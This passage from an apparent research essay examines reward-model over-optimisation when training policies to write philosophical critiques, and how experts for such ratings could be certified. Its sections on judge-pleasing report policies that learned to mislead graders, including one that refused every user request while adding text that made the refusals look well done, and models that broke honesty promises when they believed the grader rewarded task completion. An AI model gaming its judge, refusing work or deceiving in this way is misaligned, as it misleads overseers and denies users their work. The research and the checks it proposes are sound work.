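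Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the variance of the errors is a quarter of the variance of quality, this is 80%. Random errors of this kind make the proxy reward overstate progress, but they cannot make the expert reward fall.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to patterns that hold in the reward model's training data but not outside it. For example, if most critiques that contain a counterexample are good in the training data, the reward model learns to give counterexamples high scores. The policy then learns to put one in every critique, including counterexamples to claims the author never made. Critiques like that are rare in the reward model's training data, and it scores them highly.

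Larger reward models and more training data both reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance, though these were small models from the GPT-3 era. A larger policy started out better and gained less from training, but its expert reward peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point as a smaller policy's did. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the expert reward as stopping training early.

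Developers can't avoid overoptimization by skipping the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons.

### When nobody can see the fall

When training a policy on mathematics, a developer can track its accuracy and stop when accuracy peaks. For philosophical critiques, the only measure available at every step is the proxy reward, which keeps rising after the quality of the critiques has peaked, so the developer can't use it to tell when to stop.

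Experts can rate a sample of new critiques from time to time, but small samples are noisy. Suppose expert ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25 and each check uses 100 critiques. The average rating in one check has a standard error of 0.025, and the difference between two checks has a standard error of 0.035. If the developer reacts only to falls of more than two standard errors, or 0.07, they will miss a real fall of 0.05 about seven times in ten.

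Gao and colleagues point out a second gap, between the labels and what people want, which their experiment could not measure. If all the raters overvalue vivid thought experiments, for example, the policy will learn to write more of them, and every check will show progress while the critiques get worse.

### Returning to the experts for written feedback

A developer can stop near the peak, collect new judgements of what the policy now writes, update the reward model and continue training. Gao and colleagues calculated that if k successive reward models each cover an equal part of the distance d, and each is as good as the first, the final expert reward should be βd ln k higher than with one reward model. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 10, their reinforcement learning formula gives an expert reward of 4.2 for one reward model and 7.7 for four in succession.

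Ye and Benton tested this approach in two settings, with a strong language model in place of the expert. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 judged them. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged those. The judge wrote a detailed critique of each output, discussed what score it deserved, and scored it out of 100. In each setting, the proxy reward model was based on the same model as the policy.

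Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 points for plans. These gains are the full performance gap, and the table shows how much of it each method recovered. The sample figures are relative to training on the expert's scores.

| Source of the reward | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained proxy with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy with a rubric based on expert feedback | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
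| Proxy trained on written judgements, fewer samples | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Proxy trained on written judgements, more samples | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Training against the untrained proxy quickly led to over-optimisation. The figures reported for this proxy also depend on the expert, because the researchers had the expert score the policy every 50 to 100 steps and kept the last version before the score fell.

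The rubric method worked in a loop:

1. The current policy writes new outputs, and the expert judges them.
2. A strong model reads ten of these judgements alongside the proxy's own, and writes a rubric that should bring the proxy closer to the expert. The researchers generate 10 or 20 such rubrics and keep the three that agree best with the expert on 800 to 960 other outputs.
3. The policy trains for 50 steps against the average score from these rubrics.
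4. The expert scores about 100 new outputs. If the average has not fallen significantly, training continues from step 3. If it has, the loop returns to step 1.

The expert did most of their work comparing rubrics and checking for over-optimisation, and very little writing the rubrics. For stories, almost all the improvement came before the second set of rubrics. For plans, the rubrics did no better than the proxy with its original instructions. Gao and colleagues' calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first. But the rewritten rubrics generally agreed less well with the expert on the trained policy's stories than the first rubrics had on the original policy's stories.

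Giving the proxy a few complete judgements as examples was mostly less effective than giving it a rubric. Choosing outputs on which the proxy was inconsistent or disagreed with the expert was no better than choosing outputs at random.

Changing the proxy's weights worked much better. Ye and Benton trained it to reproduce the expert's whole written judgement, then updated it at fixed intervals with judgements of the policy's latest outputs. For stories, the smallest version began with 3,000 judgements and added 1,500 every 500 steps. The first batch had to be large because training on only a few judgements made the proxy agree with the expert less than it had before training.

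The expert didn't need to give scores. In one variant, the proxy received only the expert's critique of a story and used it to write its own judgement. It was then trained to write the same judgement without the critique. This also recovered about 80% of the gap, so an expert who dislikes scoring philosophical arguments might be able to supply comments alone.

Discarding the comments did much more harm. When the proxy was trained only on the expert's scores, with as much data as the largest story run, the policy over-optimised it within 200 steps after every update. Each update restored the proxy's agreement with the expert, but the policy soon found new outputs that the proxy overrated.

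Two differences could explain this failure. The scores-only proxy had learned from less information, and it scored immediately, while the others wrote out a judgement first. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, judges that reasoned before scoring but had learned from scores alone were also over-optimised. Writing a judgement before scoring is therefore not enough if the judge hasn't learned from written judgements.

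This is a reason for caution about the judge in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, which learned from scores alone and gives its rating immediately. It ranks new critiques well, but that doesn't show that its ratings would stay reliable while a policy is trained against it for 200 steps.

Fresh feedback also kept the proxy useful for longer during training. In the story setting, Ye and Benton used the proxy from each round to train the original policy from the beginning. Training against the proxy that was trained only on the original policy's stories did not recover the full gap, but training against those from the second and third rounds did. The difference appeared only after several hundred steps. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on stories like the original policy's, so testing them on such stories would not have revealed it.

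These savings are large when the expert is a model, but the remaining work would still be demanding for people. At half an hour each, the first 3,000 written judgements would take 1,500 hours, and there would be more of these judgements than all of LMCA's ratings. A human expert's comments may also be less regular than a model's and harder to learn from. In the planning setting, the expert and the proxy were both Claude models, which may already have judged plans alike. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks, so the exact percentages could easily change.

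### Advantage correlation

Before spending weeks on training, a developer would like to know whether a proxy will help. Ye and Benton used the *advantage correlation*. For each prompt, they correlate the proxy's scores with the expert's across several outputs, and then average the correlations over all prompts:

ρ = average over prompts of corr(A_expert, A_proxy)

A is the advantage, an output's score relative to the average for its prompt. Suppose an expert scores four critiques of one position 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and the proxy scores them 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. The correlation between their scores is 0.92.

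The statistic follows from what a training step does. To a first approximation, a step changes the probability of each output in proportion to its proxy advantage, so an output with probability π gains ηπA_proxy, where η is the size of the step. The resulting change in the average expert reward is

η × average of (expert reward × A_proxy).

This is positive whenever the expert, on average, favours the outputs that the proxy favours. A positive correlation should therefore mean that the next step helps.

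The correlation was useful for choosing between proxies of the same kind, because rubrics with a higher correlation at the start usually led to better policies. It was less useful for comparing different kinds of proxy. Some proxies with example judgements had a high correlation, but the policy over-optimised against them faster than against rubrics.

It was also a poor guide to whether training was still working. The correlation falls as the policy changes, and in later rounds it was sometimes positive while the expert reward was falling. When Ye and Benton used the formula to predict the course of a whole run, it nearly always predicted improvement, even where the expert reward fell. They suggest that some failures are too sudden for the formula to predict. In one run, the expert reward collapsed when the stories became extremely long and began to switch between languages. An average over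 mostly normal stories gives little warning of such a change.

Measuring the correlation precisely took around a thousand expert judgements. At ten minutes each, that is about 170 hours of a philosopher's time, and the result applies only to the current policy.

### Learning to please the judge

Over-optimisation doesn't require the model to strategise, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including text that misleads the judge. Gao and colleagues mention an early example from training with human feedback, in which a robotic hand learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. In 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed the same problem with language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Training on human approval made the models better at convincing people that their answers were right, without making the answers right more often.

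Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that their formulas might fail once models could. In a March 2026 study, Liu and colleagues showed small models doing this. They trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters each, against different kinds of judges. gpt-oss-120b served as the expert, as it had in the judges' training.

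Every policy trained against a judge that gave a score immediately ended up badly over-optimised. Larger judges only delayed the decline. Neither a penalty for moving away from the original policy nor a rubric for each prompt prevented it, although the rubrics had improved the judge's agreement with the expert.

When policies were trained against judges that had learned to copy the expert's reasoning, their scores from the expert rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then rapidly. The researchers read 100 outputs from one of these policies and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. It refused each request and added text that made the refusal look justified and well executed. The expert still failed to recognise this pattern after the researchers rewrote its instructions to describe it.

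The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training. On a public creative writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the outputs of this 8-billion-parameter policy to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons, which placed the policy above several leading models of the time.

A person would notice such a refusal at once. A developer could miss it by relying on a stronger model to do the checking, as Ye and Benton did, and seeing only its scores. In Liu and colleagues' study, both the proxy reward and the supposed expert reward were excellent. The study also doesn't show that human experts would be safe judges, because a policy trained on their approval would have found tricks that work on people.

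A policy can also learn to seek reward in general, beyond any particular trick. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

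To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then did a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points during training. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b. On average, changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 33 points, and by 86 points in a copy trained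 to cheat on tests.

These results come mostly from coding and from models without safety training, so they don't show how strong the effect would be in a policy that writes critiques. It could plausibly occur there too, because a policy trained on philosophers' ratings could learn which schools its raters belong to and write what each school likes. It would then get high scores from the same people who check it.

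A developer could adapt the experiment by giving two copies of the policy different documents about graders. The first copy's documents state that graders love thought experiments, and the second's that graders distrust them. Both sets state that users want the most damaging objection, whatever its form. If the first copy builds many more of its critiques on thought experiments than the second does, the policy is choosing objections based on its beliefs about graders instead of on which objection most damages the argument.

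### Judges that prefer the model's prose

Some of a judge's errors exist before training begins. In September 2026, researchers at Meta reported that leading models preferred AI-written sections of research papers to the originals. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), they removed a section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from a published computer-science paper and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 took turns as writer and judge, and the judge saw each pair in both orders. The judges chose the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each section first, the replacement scored higher every time.

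The rubrics tended to reward covering many points and to penalise deliberate omissions. A policy trained against a judge using them would learn to cover everything. The untrained Qwen model that judged LMCA's critiques had a similar bias towards model-written text.

As a remedy, *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), Meta's paper on research agents, proposes training a policy with rubrics aligned to expert writing. A model compares expert passages with AI-written alternatives and revises the instructions for writing rubrics until the expert passages score higher. The researchers then train the policy against the new rubrics and repeat the process with its improved outputs. In a preliminary test on five held-out papers, the AI-written passages initially scored an average of 4.2 points higher than the expert passages, but after seven revisions the expert passages scored 2.8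 points higher.

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,243 paper sections. On a scale where the human originals score 10, it reached 9.6 on the strictest of three rubrics. Stories improved from 2.8 to 8.2, but Wikipedia articles only from 2.7 to 4.0. The same method produced the rubrics used for these scores, and the researchers accept that those rubrics may still favour their own model.

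The only evidence from people is 38 blind judgements. Researchers preferred the trained model's versions of sections from their own papers to the untrained model's by 16 to 2, and readers preferred its stories by 19 to 1. Splits this lopsided are very unlikely to be luck, so the training clearly improved the writing. But none of the judgements compared the trained model with a human author, so they can't confirm that it writes nearly as well as the experts, which is what the score of 9.6 suggests.

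The method also assumes that the expert's version is the better one. This may often be true of an introduction that its authors have revised for months, but it is not safe to assume for critiques. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI-written reviews of journal articles with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had considered unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure King and Worthington could construct. One measure relied on an AI judge, which could share the bias that Meta found. However, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that former journal editors also preferred the AI reviews in most cases, without knowing who had written them.

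If a developer revised a rubric until the human reviews scored higher, the rubric would reward whatever distinguishes human reviews, even when the other version is better. The developer can avoid this by having experts compare the two versions blind before anyone writes a rubric, and using only the pairs in which the experts prefer the human version.

### When to check, when to update and when to stop

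The experiments above support the following procedure for a developer who wants to train a policy to write critiques and has a few experts available, though the exact numbers are judgement calls.

1. **Set a starting point.** Reserve 50 positions that neither the policy nor the reward model will train on. Experts rate one critique of each by the untrained policy, which takes about eight hours.
2. **Train for 50 steps, then check.** The policy writes a new critique of each reserved position. Experts rate these mixed with some of the old ones, without knowing which are which, so that a change in their own standards doesn't look like a change in the policy. If the difference between old and new ratings of a position has a standard deviation of 0.3, the average difference has a standard error of 0.04. Only a fall of about 0.08 will stand out in one check, so the developer should also watch the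 trend over several.
3. **Watch the cheap signals at every step.** These include the length of critiques, how much they resemble each other, whether the proxy reward is close to its maximum, and how much of the text praises or defends the critique instead of discussing the position. A second model judge, whose scores never enter training, can help. Li and colleagues do something similar when agents build benchmarks, by testing each version on models whose results the agents never see. Since one trick can fool several judges, agreement between them is no reason to skip the experts.
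4. **Read complete outputs.** At each check, someone should read the ten critiques with the highest proxy rewards and the ten on which the judges disagree most. A trick that is invisible in the scores may be obvious on the page.
5. **Update when the rewards part.** If the proxy reward has risen over two checks and the expert reward has not, stop training. Experts then write comments on a few hundred of the latest critiques, including the overrated ones, and the developer adds these to the reward model's training data. Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse, so training should resume from the last version that did well with the experts, or start again from the original policy.
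6. **Use other experts for the final test.** Philosophers who have supplied no ratings or comments, preferably from a different school, compare the final policy's critiques with those of earlier versions. If they see no improvement, the policy has probably learned the first panel's tastes.

The interval between checks depends on the reward model. Fifty steps suits an untrained proxy or one that learned only from scores. Ye and Benton went 250 to 800 steps between updates with proxies trained on written judgements. Even then, checks should not become less frequent as training continues, because Liu and colleagues' policies behaved normally for hundreds of steps before they learned to fool the judge.

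Training should end when a new round of expert comments improves results by no more than the checks' margin of error. It should also end if the experts can no longer explain why one critique is better than another, because the reward model can then learn little from their ratings except their taste. If the money for expert checks runs out first, the developer should keep the last version the experts approved, even if the proxy reward is still rising quickly.

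## Who certifies the experts

A developer trusts a reward model because its scores match those of experts, and trusts the experts because other people vouch for them. A university gave them doctorates, a colleague recommended them, or their ratings agree with those of raters someone chose earlier. But the developer also needs a reason to trust the people who vouch for the experts. The chain of reasons either goes on forever, returns to someone already in it, or stops at someone the developer trusts without a further reason.

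A developer who doubts a mathematics grader can compare the grader's marks with an answer key or a proof, regardless of who recommended the grader. Critiques of philosophical arguments have no answer key, so checking their graders means relying on other experts, whose judgement also needs certifying.

### Older versions of the regress

Philosophers have known a general form of this regress since antiquity as the problem of the criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* reduces it to the questions of which propositions are true and how we can tell. Answering either one seems to require answering the other first. A developer faces the same problem in asking which critiques are good and who can tell.

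Roderick Chisholm, the philosopher who revived the problem in the twentieth century, recognised three responses to it. A *particularist* starts from particular cases. For example, a developer who is sure that the first Aunt Dahlia critique fails could hire people who see why. A *methodist* starts from a general criterion, such as having published ten papers in ethics, and accepts the ratings of anyone who meets it. A *sceptic* holds that neither of them can begin. Chisholm thought that all three beg the question, because each assumes something that the others reject. He preferred particularism because it allows progress, but he denied that the problem has a solution.

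Most developers would probably be particularists about clear cases. If ten well-published ethicists all gave the first Aunt Dahlia critique a perfect score, a developer who had followed the logic would doubt the ethicists. But this approach helps only where clear cases exist. Other philosophers recommend *reflective equilibrium*, which means revising particular judgements and general standards together until they fit as well as possible. A developer does this by dropping a rater who fails the clear cases, then reconsidering one of those cases if every remaining rater disagrees with its expected answer.

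The sociologist Harry Collins found a similar circle in physics and called it the *experimenters' regress*. Franklin (1999) summarises it in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*: a correct outcome is one that a good apparatus produces, and a good apparatus is one that produces the correct outcome.

Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* recounts Collins's main example, the search for gravitational waves. In 1969 Joseph Weber claimed that a large aluminium bar had registered about seven bursts of waves a day, far more than cosmological theories allowed. Six other experiments found nothing. Weber criticised all six, and some of his critics found fault with five of them. Physicists could not tell which detectors worked without knowing whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, and they could not know that without a working detector. The scientists Collins interviewed judged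 the rival groups partly by the size and prestige of their universities, the style of their presentations and even their nationality.

Collins concluded that no set of scientific criteria could have settled the matter. Feiten points out that this doesn't follow, since people may use poor criteria when better ones exist. A developer who picks raters by the fame of their departments may likewise be overlooking better evidence of expertise.

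### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts* (2001), Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals, interests and biases, and track records. An engineer would face this problem in choosing between two philosophers who scored the strength of the same critique at 0.30 and 0.83, as two of LMCA's raters did for the critique about the person born without legs.

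The engineer could start with the experts' arguments. Goldman distinguishes statements that a novice can check from those that only an expert can. A novice can check almost everything in the Aunt Dahlia critiques. Once someone points out the mistake in the first one, the engineer can see it and no longer needs to trust anybody. In the freedom case, the engineer understands every word but still can't tell how much the example should count.

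Goldman allows that a novice can judge expertise indirectly in such cases. If one philosopher rebuts every point and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't judge the rebuttals. Quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, since coached witnesses give them too. Even comparing who left points unanswered is little help when a language model has written the arguments, because a model can produce a plausible reply to anything.

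Asking more philosophers helps only if their opinions are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of some evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Let H be the claim that a critique is sound, and suppose experts X and Y both assert it. The ratio for their joint verdict is

[P(X asserts H | H) / P(X asserts H | not H)] × [P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H) / P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and not H)].

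Suppose the probability of H starts at 50%, and X calls 80% of sound critiques and 20% of unsound ones sound. The first ratio is 4, and X's verdict raises the probability of H to 80%. The table uses invented figures to show what Y's agreement adds.

| Second expert | Agrees with X if the critique is sound | Agrees with X if it is unsound | Second ratio | Probability that the critique is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
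| Copies X | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |
| Follows X 40% of the time, right or wrong | 40% | 40% | 1 | 80% |
| Partly independent | 85% | 60% | 1.42 | 85% |
| Independent and as accurate as X | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |

Y's agreement adds evidence that X is right only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Y could meet this condition by judging the critique without hearing X's opinion, as LMCA's raters do at first. Y could also listen to X's reasons, look for objections X missed, and agree only after answering them.

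A smaller group can therefore outweigh a larger one. If everyone is right 70% of the time, and two philosophers independently give one answer while a teacher and four pupils who copy the teacher give the other, the probability that the two philosophers are right is 70%. The same applies to organisations. Epoch AI publishes models' LMCA scores, but it takes them from the Conceptual Reasoning Index's leaderboard, so finding the same score in both places is no evidence that the score is right.

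Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. An established authority certifies trainees who have mastered the methods and accepted the claims it considers fundamental. If one of the two philosophers trained in a department that relies heavily on thought experiments, the doctorate shows that this philosopher uses them as the department does, but it can't show whether the department gives them too much weight.

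Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This may be partly because companies funded more promising drugs, but a gap that large is a good reason to ask who paid for a study. An engineer could likewise find out whether either philosopher has published a defence of the position under attack. A bias that affects a whole discipline is much harder to detect, because the people a novice would ask about it have the same bias. Mizrahi goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* and argues that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

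Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. A novice can therefore verify, without learning astronomy, that an astronomer has been right many times. An expert verified in this way can then vouch for many others whom they have trained or assessed.

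There is no such day for the critique about freedom. The engineer could check both philosophers' records on critiques that depend on logic, but both records may be perfect and the two may still disagree on this one. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a *cognitive island* if only an expert can recognise another expert in it and it has no link to another field with a test that outsiders can use. Morality and aesthetics are plausible examples. Nguyen argues that expert testimony on an island can still be useful, but warns that people with poor judgement may choose poor experts, who then confirm that judgement.

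A developer could automate that trap. Suppose the first panel overrates vivid thought experiments, and a reward model learns to do the same. If the developer then recruits new raters partly for their agreement with the reward model, each round will bring in more people who like vivid thought experiments and will raise measured agreement.

### Where the chain can stop

One response is to test raters on related tasks with known answers, such as finding planted flaws, solving logic problems and making forecasts, and trust those who do well to judge the rest. Physicists tried something similar with gravitational waves. Some of Weber's critics sent electrostatic pulses of known strength into their detectors, and the results suggested that their detectors were at least as sensitive as his. Collins objected that this kind of calibration assumes the substitute signal is nearly identical to the unknown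 one. One researcher challenged that assumption because the pulse was applied to one end of a bar, whereas a gravitational wave acts on all of it.

A planted flaw is also a substitute signal. Someone who notices that an argument uses "free" in two senses may still be a poor judge of whether an example about freedom should persuade anyone. Perovic (2017) explains in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* that the physicist Allan Franklin defends calibration as a reasonable way to validate results. Franklin also argues that the gravitational-wave case is not typical of physics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*. This defends physics well, but a critique that rests on intuition is more like the gravitational-wave case. For such critiques, test questions are better at excluding bad raters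 than at identifying good ones.

A developer can also look for support from methods that work differently. Ian Hacking argued that if two very different kinds of instrument show the same pattern of dots, it would be a preposterous coincidence if both had produced it by error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* accepts this argument but adds that it doesn't help when only one kind of instrument is available. For the Aunt Dahlia argument, a developer has several methods available. A logician can write out the premises in symbols, raters can score the critiques blind, and a debater can try to defend the failed one. If all three identify the same mistake, a shared error is unlikely.

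The usual objection is that judgements can fit together perfectly and still be false. More independent methods are less likely to agree on a false answer by coincidence. But the methods used on the critique about freedom aren't fully independent, because they all rely on a person's intuition. Writing the argument in symbols can't show how compelling its example is, and a debate about the example ends with a judge's reaction.

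Institutions offer a third place to stop. Laboratories that measure lead in drinking water, for example, rely on a chain of accreditation:

1. An accreditation body assesses the laboratory. The OECD gives ISO/IEC 17025 as the international standard for calibration laboratories and ISO/IEC 17011 as the one for accreditation bodies themselves.
2. Senior staff from other accreditation bodies evaluate that body. As ILAC, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, explains, they visit its office and also watch its assessors inspect laboratories.
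3. Regional organisations manage these evaluations, and a global organisation recognises the regional ones. ILAC had that role until 1 January 2026, when a new body took it over, according to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, a page by the international weights and measures bureau.

The chain ends with peers who evaluate one another. The IAF, the forum for accreditation bodies that merged with ILAC into the new organisation, states that confidence still comes from peer evaluation. Contact with the laboratories' actual work keeps these peers honest. IAAC, the regional body for the Americas, describes proficiency testing as a comparison between laboratories to assess their performance. Several laboratories measure the same thing, and if one reports twice as much lead as the others, it has to find out why.

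An accreditation scheme for raters could copy much of this. An independent body could send the same forty critiques to panels at several developers, include ten with planted flaws, and watch some of the raters at work. It could suspend a panel that missed most of the flaws. One objection is that outliers among philosophers may be the only people who are right, whereas a water sample has a true lead content whatever the laboratories report. The scheme could reduce this danger by penalising only missed flaws and undeclared interests, and treating other disagreements as information. It would then usefully certify that raters are careful and honest, but not that they have good judgement.

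The last option is to treat no one as the final authority and keep every rating open to challenge. A developer would publish ratings with reasons, let anyone dispute them, and retrain the reward model when a challenge succeeds. Someone still has to decide which challenges succeed, which seems to raise the question of who certifies that person. But a challenger needs no authority if other people can check the argument. For example, a student can correct a professor's rating of an argument by pointing out that its first premise only reports a belief.

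Challenging ratings works less well when the challenger offers only a different intuition. It is also slow, because a policy may have trained on a bad rating for months before anyone objects. Models can also generate more challenges than any panel can read, so a developer would have to limit them, perhaps by requiring each one to name a specific claim in the critique that the raters misjudged.

These options work best together. Checkable questions can exclude incompetent raters, and different methods can confirm judgements about logic. Accreditation can make both routine, and open challenge can correct mistakes that the others missed. For critiques that depend on intuition, the developer relies on some people's reactions without further justification, and should disclose whose they are.

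### Safeguards in current projects

According to Cooper and colleagues, Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of LMCA's 1,461 critiques, and Caspar Oesterheld rated the rest. A model's LMCA score therefore largely measures how closely its judgements match Cooper's. Relying mostly on one rater has advantages, since one person applies more consistent standards than a changing group, and researchers can study that person's habits.

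The main safeguard is that other people rated some of the same critiques. The dataset has 2,140 ratings of 1,461 critiques, which is 679 more than one rating each. At least 222 of those additional ratings went to the 52 critiques in the rating test, leaving at most 457 for the other 1,409. At least 952 critiques, or 65% of the collection, therefore have a rating from only one person. Cooper and colleagues report that she didn't know which critiques were in the test, while the other raters usually did, so her scores there should reflect how she normally works. When a rater revises a score, the dataset also keeps the original.

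These safeguards all operate within a small group. Oesterheld wrote most of the decision theory questions in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, and Cooper validated them, so each has vouched for the other's work. This matters little for decision theory, because a third person can work through the answers. For LMCA, it would help if philosophers unconnected to the project rated a random sample of 100 critiques that only one person has rated.

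Other studies replace the human expert with a stronger model. In Ye and Benton's experiments, the same Claude model commented on outputs, wrote rubrics from its comments and scored the final results. This is a fair way to test whether a proxy can learn an expert's judgement with few resources, because the expert's taste doesn't need to be good for that test. But concluding that the trained policy writes better research plans would be circular, since the only evidence is scores from the model whose judgement it learned.

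Ye and Benton acknowledge the substitution and present it as a scaled-down version of people supervising models. They report that when Claude Opus 4.1 graded the same task repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. That shows the scores are fairly reliable, but not that they are valid. It is still unknown whether researchers would prefer the new plans, and a blind comparison of a few dozen old and new plans would begin to answer that.

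Cooper and colleagues tie their model judge more closely to human ratings. To measure how well a model writes critiques, they show the judge the scoring guide and three human-rated critiques of the same position, then ask it to rate the model's critique. They report fairly accurate results. The method is weakest on original critiques, because one that attacks a premise nobody had questioned may have little in common with the three examples.

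Developers also help to build tests that rank their own models. Cooper and colleagues created the Conceptual Reasoning Index in collaboration with Anthropic, and two of the six people who announced the index work there. Anthropic's Opus 5 ranked first. Nothing suggests that the collaboration changed the ranking. A company that cares about conceptual reasoning may simply put more effort into both measuring it and training for it.

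Two safeguards are that Cooper and Oesterheld work at Redwood Research, a separate organisation, and that outsiders can request access to LMCA. But the researchers used model judges to help choose critiques, and Cooper checked the ratings on which she disagreed most with the strongest judges. If most of those judges came from one company, its models could have influenced which ratings she reconsidered. However, choosing critiques that confused those judges could also have made the test harder for that company's models. An outside group could settle much of this by collecting new critiques and ratings without help from any developer, keeping them secret and running all the models itself.

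### Experts on questions of value

Goldman separates a field's *primary* questions, such as whether utilitarianism is true, from its *secondary* questions, which are about the arguments and evidence bearing on the primary ones. A philosopher can be completely wrong about utilitarianism and still know the arguments better than almost anyone. Goldman accepts that such a person is an expert in a weak sense. LMCA mostly needs experts of this kind. But a policy that advises people on what they ought to do also needs judgements on primary questions, and it is much less clear that anyone is an expert on those.

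There is a serious case for deferring to moral philosophers even there, because they have heard more objections, notice sooner when two principles conflict, and have had more time to think. Many moral mistakes start from a false belief or a bad inference, and training can help prevent both. In the critique about choosing a deaf embryo, a philosopher is likely to know the standard objections to person-affecting views. A reader who has never met those objections has less information, and that doesn't make their judgement more independent. Majorities have also been badly wrong about how to treat minorities, so a moral view's popularity doesn't guarantee that it is right.

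Besides the missing track record, disagreement is a reason to doubt that anyone is a moral expert. In 2008 the philosopher Sarah McGrath called a belief controversial if someone else denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than that you are. If controversial moral beliefs don't amount to knowledge, and expertise requires knowledge, then nobody is an expert on the questions that divide equally informed philosophers. The argument doesn't apply to moral claims that nearly everyone accepts, but a developer doesn't need experts for those.

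The hardest cases are those where most experts agree and most of the public disagrees with them. Suppose 90% of moral philosophers, but only 40% of the public, think that the interests of people born in 300 years count as much as those of people alive today. The developer should first find out why, for example by having a random sample of the public read the philosophers' best arguments and having the philosophers read the public's best objections. If support in the public sample rises to 80%, and both sides' arguments were presented fairly, much of the gap came from unfamiliarity with the arguments. If neither group changes its view, the gap may come from differing values, or from intuitions that philosophical training encourages. The developer then has little evidence about which group is right, and has to ask who is entitled to decide.

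Collins held that science can offer the best available advice but can't take over moral and political decisions, and the same seems true of moral philosophy. If the developer alone chooses the panel, it has a commercial interest in the result. If philosophers choose it, they will tend to pick people who share their training. Drawing the panel by lot from the public avoids both problems, but somebody still has to write its questions and select its reading. A model with users in a hundred countries also has no single public to draw from.

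A reasonable compromise is to divide the work. For the critique of approval voting, political scientists can judge the logic, and a random sample of voters can judge how much the problem matters. People affected by a decision should also sit on the panel. Goldman mentions the concern that a community that excludes some viewpoints may fail to gather or appreciate relevant evidence. A panel without deaf members may misjudge the argument about deaf embryos because it knows too little about deaf people's lives. For the position on forced relocation, the panel should include people who would have to move.

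An organisation independent of the developer could appoint these groups and publish their membership, reasons and dissents. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* observes that a society that depends on experts needs considerable trust in them. People have more reason to trust a panel whose selection they can inspect and contest. If the experts and the public still disagree, a model that gives advice can explain both views. Where the developer has to choose one rule for everybody, such as which requests the model refuses, the philosophers' agreement is a reason for the public to reconsider, but it doesn't give the philosophers the right to overrule the public.
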